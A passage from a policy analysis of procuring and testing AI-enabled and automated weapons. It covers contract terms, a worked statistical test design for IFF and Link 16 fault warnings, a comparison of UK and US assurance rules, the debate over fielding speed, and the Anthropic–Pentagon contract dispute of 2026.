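| Rights to training and evaluation data | Checking whether the data included gulls at night |
| Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the model weights and settings | Recovering the model if the supplier fails or refuses access |
| Disclosure of outside models and components | Finding other systems that may share the fault |
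| Minimum notice before a supplier changes or withdraws a service | Testing the new version before crews depend on it |
| Ring-fenced money for monitoring and retraining | Correcting the model without negotiating a new contract |

Small companies may resist, because the model and its data can be most of what they own. CSIS acknowledges that existing terms can hurt such firms. Escrow is a reasonable compromise, but it may not help after an incident if the third party releases the model only when the supplier fails or refuses access. The contract should also allow release after a serious incident.

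It should also require the detector to log the time of each alarm, the model version, what the screen showed and what the soldier did. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, American rules that took effect in September 2026 require programmers who use AI to write the department's software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Those rules don't cover how a model performs in a weapon, but they show that the department can demand version records.

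Terms for updates are harder to write, because fully testing each update would take too long. CSIS proposes a quick route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operation, and a full one for material changes, such as a new design or a new setting. This would save time, but it sorts updates by what the developer changed rather than by how the detector's behaviour changed, which is what users care about. The update that doubled the false alarms could have counted as routine under CSIS's definition. Running every new version on a fixed set of gull recordings would take a few hours and probably would have caught the problem.

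CSIS also wants contracts to specify who decides on retraining and which events will prompt that decision, such as a drop in performance or incident reports from operators. Such a trigger works only if soldiers have a way to report problems, which the airfield's crews lacked.

### A worked example: losing identification without knowing it

This example is an illustration. The figures are invented, and the US Navy has not published a requirement like it. The watch team on USS Gettysburg believed that IFF and the Link 16 network were working when both had faults. No supplier could promise that IFF will never fail, so the buyer would require that crews find out when it does:

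- If IFF or Link 16 stops supplying current data, the ship's combat system displays a warning within ten seconds in at least 99 per cent of cases.
- It gives no more than one false warning a day.
- When one of these sources has failed, watch teams fire on fewer than 5 per cent of returning friendly aircraft.
- In the same conditions, they engage more than 90 per cent of incoming missiles in time.

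Without the term on missiles, a team could pass by never firing.

For the test, engineers would introduce four faults. They would block IFF replies on their way to the software that controls engagements, leave old replies on the screen, cut Link 16, and cut IFF and Link 16 together. They would test each fault with a settled watch and just after a change of watch, and with full and reduced radar coverage, for a total of 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. The contract must give testers the access they need to introduce the faults, because a supplier may otherwise refuse or charge extra.

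A computer could test the warning without a crew by introducing each condition 19 times, with varied timing and air traffic, for a total of 304 trials. If the warning appears on time in every trial, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than 1 per cent of cases.

Six watch teams would then face each condition twice in a simulator, once with a friendly jet and once with a missile, in random order. Fault-free trials, mixed in at random, would keep the teams from expecting a fault every time. A pass requires that the teams fire on no more than one friendly jet in 96 trials and miss no more than four missiles in 96. If the trials are independent, these results support the 5 and 90 per cent limits with 95 per cent confidence. They aren't fully independent, because one weak team could make most of the errors, so adding teams would be better than giving each team more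 trials.

With this pass mark, a ship whose true rate of firing on friendly jets was 1 per cent would fail this part of the test a quarter of the time by chance. Yet a ship that passed could still have a true rate of 4 per cent, so a pass gives pilots limited assurance. To show a rate below 1 per cent while allowing one error, testers would need 473 trials with friendly jets, almost five times as many as in this test. The buyer must set the pass mark before the test, because afterwards everyone will know which choice lets the ship pass.

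The withdrawal rule depends on logs from software on the ship, which would compare the IFF replies that the antenna received with those that reached the combat system and count every loss that produced no warning. Suppose the contract allows one such loss per 1,000 hours at sea, and three within 500 hours would end the approval. A ship with exactly the permitted rate would have three or more losses by chance in about 1.4 per cent of 500-hour periods, while a ship with ten times that rate would have them in about 88 per cent.

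The ship could stay deployed during a withdrawal. The strike group could route returning jets away from it and hand air defence to another ship until engineers had corrected the fault and repeated the test. The 304 automated trials would run again after each software update, but the crew trials would be needed only if the update changed the display or the rules for firing.

### Three sets of official rules

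No official rule requires such an exercise in this form. Britain's JSP 936 comes closest in scope, because it covers every defence project that includes AI. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, whether or not they use a learned model. A framework that Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2026 will cover AI models across the US Department of Defense.

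*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the framework and the approvals under Directive 3000.09. The British column draws on CSIS and the directive.

| | JSP 936 | Directive 3000.09 | Fiscal 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A risk owner, whose seniority depends on a five-level risk rating | Three senior officials before development, and three before fielding | A team led by the Chief Digital and AI Office sets the assessment process |
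| Evidence | Tests across the conditions of use, at their limits and beyond them | Realistic developmental and operational tests | Performance standards and test procedures, due by 1 June 2027 |
| After a change | Further assurance whenever someone modifies the model | New tests if the system's operating state changes | Left to the team |
| Main gap | Few concrete contract terms | Waivers and exemptions | No assessments due until January 2028 |

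JSP 936 gives the best account of what evidence a buyer should want, but it relies on staff who can judge that evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on the directive's first year, *Laying the Groundwork*, recognises the need for qualified people, but CSIS notes that it sets out no training specifically for those who buy AI. In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important guide to the evidence suppliers will have to produce.

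Directive 3000.09 requires a stricter review, in which senior officials from several offices must agree. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive also exempts systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks under an operator's supervision, though these must still go through testing. Aegis and Patriot, the classic examples of exempt systems, are also the ones with the best-documented friendly-fire accidents.

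Through the fiscal 2026 act, Congress now requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver and give its reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that nobody has to tell the committees if a waiver runs longer than expected.

The new assessment framework has no pass marks yet. Congress left the department to set them, so the law does not fix a standard that would soon be out of date. The department must assess only "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, excluding any still in research or testing. The user threshold could exclude a targeting model that 40 people use, although its errors might matter more than those of an office chatbot with a million users. The schedule is also slow for this technology. A programme that changed its model every three months from January 2026 would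 have used eight models before the first assessments were due.

### The revision of the weapons directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The department does not appear to have published a new version that autumn, though it may have issued one without announcing it.

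Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, before there was any new text. He asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

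An annual review could improve reliability if officials used it to add lessons from accidents and trials. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the Pentagon directive's definitions instead of replacing them, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters to a buyer because it determines which systems need senior approval.

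Congress might also write some of the policy into law. The House draft of the next defence act would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures that identify who authorises, supervises and stops each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues report that the Senate draft is more detailed but doesn't directly address waivers. They suggest that any detailed rules should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to check whether they still work.

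### The dispute over speed

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of release and lets a board waive requirements not set by statute. These could include much of the 2024 test manual, which is department policy, but not the new assessment framework, which Congress put into law. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

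Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also kills people, because a soldier without a drone detector is in danger every night that testers spend improving it. Goussac and Boulanin report that in Ukraine an advantage from new AI can disappear within months, as the enemy finds a countermeasure. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online market of more than 1,000 products. In Britain, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) urged the Ministry of Defence to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development. The committee deliberately left questions about safe and reliable weapons to an earlier House of Lords inquiry, so its report is better evidence of the harm done by delay than of the risks of moving too fast.

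Suppose ten bases each face one drone attack a month. A new detector would stop 60 per cent of the attacks now, or 80 per cent after three months of testing and correction. If the bases have no other defence, fielding the detector now would stop 10 × 3 × 0.6 = 18 attacks in those three months that would otherwise get through. But if sentries already stop 70 per cent, and commanders send them elsewhere when the detector arrives, the bases would stop 18 attacks instead of 21. Whether early fielding helps or does harm therefore depends on the defence the detector replaces. A sensible commander would keep the sentries until testing had shown that the detector could replace them.

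The other argument for speed is that use reveals faults sooner than testing. A thousand detectors in service can accumulate more hours of use in a day than a test team can in a year. But early use is a poor substitute for testing unless the contract pays for logs and assigns someone to read them. American Patriots had no recorders connected in the Gulf War. Evidence that Watchkeeper's backup computer was unusable was in data from earlier flights, but investigators found it only after a crash.

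Critics reply that units receive systems whose weaknesses nobody has identified. This matters most when a mistake is fatal and can't be reversed, as with a missile launch, and less when a person can check the result before acting.

Whether 30 days is long enough also depends on the system. Testers could run the cargo-manifest test suggested earlier on a language model in a day. A detector that has to be tested with soldiers and real drones, in real weather, would take longer. If testers took ten days to prepare and then ran ten independent trials a day, they would have 200 trials by the deadline. Even if the detector missed nothing, those trials would show only that its miss rate was below about 1.5 per cent in that month's weather.

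Hegseth applied the case for speed to counter-drone systems in a memo of 28 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he had issued a corrected version by 10 November. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the original told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. It said officials should give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The article mentions no such duty for those who approve a request, so officials may have more to explain when they reject one out of caution than when they approve one carelessly.

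The memo also requires services to use one another's test results when they face the same threat. This avoids repeating tests such as checks for radio interference. But a learned model may face the same threat against a different background, as when the imaginary detector moved to a wooded valley, and the earlier results may not apply. The memo bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Someone will have to decide whether retraining a model or moving it to new terrain counts as a material change.

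Under the memo's sensible standard, delivery counts as a success only if operators also have the training, permissions and staff to use the system safely.

Another memo, signed two days later, created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its staff will try out a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these in one organisation would bring testers closer to real operations. But people who want a system quickly would also be judging whether it works, so an independent observer should see the trials and the raw results.

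### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each meant by reliable

The same question arose in the contract dispute between the department and Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses of its model Claude, one of them fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. Basumallik and colleagues write that the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and that Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the argument.

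Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than any buyer, but reliability also depends on the weapon, the sensors and the conditions of use, which the department knows better. If Directive 3000.09 works as intended, senior officials will reject a weapon that tests badly, and Anthropic's limit adds little. The limit matters more if officials waive the review or shorten the tests. Either side could strengthen its case with results from a simulated weapon that used the model, including how often it attacked the wrong target and how often it recognised that it should stop.

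The department sees a supplier that can restrict or withdraw a model as a reliability risk. The June memorandum directs agencies to use contracts to stop companies from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A commander needs this assurance during an operation. But a supplier may also find a dangerous fault and want to switch off the affected version at once. The contract could let the supplier warn every user immediately and offer the previous version, while a named officer who is on duty at all hours decides whether to switch.

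### When a failure changed a purchase

Findings are hard to trace to particular contract terms because most defence contracts and many test reports are confidential. The clearest public cases concern decisions to stop or reduce a purchase, though neither of the two below was based on problems with a learned model.

In August 1985 the US Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after disappointing operational tests. The programme had cost about $1.8 billion. In 2022, soldiers who tested the Army's augmented-reality goggles suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then refused most of the $400 million that the Army had requested to buy up to 6,900 pairs, and provided $40 million to develop a better version.

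Tests revealed both failures before the main order, when the buyer could still refuse to pay. Accident reports usually arrive after the buyer owns the equipment, so their findings tend to lead to upgrades, such as the Patriot software written after 2003 or the Aegis corrections after Gettysburg. The supplier may be able to charge for such upgrades. An inquiry can address recommendations to contractors, as the Watchkeeper panel did, but these don't amend the contract. A buyer who wants free corrections needs a clause that makes the supplier responsible for defects found in use.

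Buyers sometimes approve a system despite bad results, as the Navy did with its unreliable infrared sensor. They may have good reasons, but they should record them so that later investigators can tell whether a risk was accepted or overlooked.

### Buying against the last accident

A vivid accident can distort the requirements written after it. The US Army's confidence in Patriot's automatic mode came from the Scud attacks of 1991, which did little to prepare crews for the many friendly jets in the air in 2003.

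A requirement based on a single accident can fail in the same way as an overfitted statistical model, which matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. If the navy required only a warning for lost Mode 5 replies, a supplier could comply fully, and an old position report from a different source might still mislead the next crew. A broader requirement that the display show the age of the latest data from every source the crew relies on would cover the Gettysburg faults and others that have not yet caused an accident.

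A remedy can also create the opposite danger. More warnings can make crews hesitate when a real missile arrives, so the worked example measures both errors. A navy that spends its whole test budget on returning jets also has no money left to test drone boats. Before writing the requirement, the buyer should compare the accident with near misses, trial failures and the hours spent in each kind of operation, to see whether the same weakness appears elsewhere.

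Testers can guard against overfitting by holding back some cases, much as they do with a learned model. In the worked example, they could tell the supplier about 12 of the 16 fault conditions and have people who had not read the Gettysburg report choose the other four.
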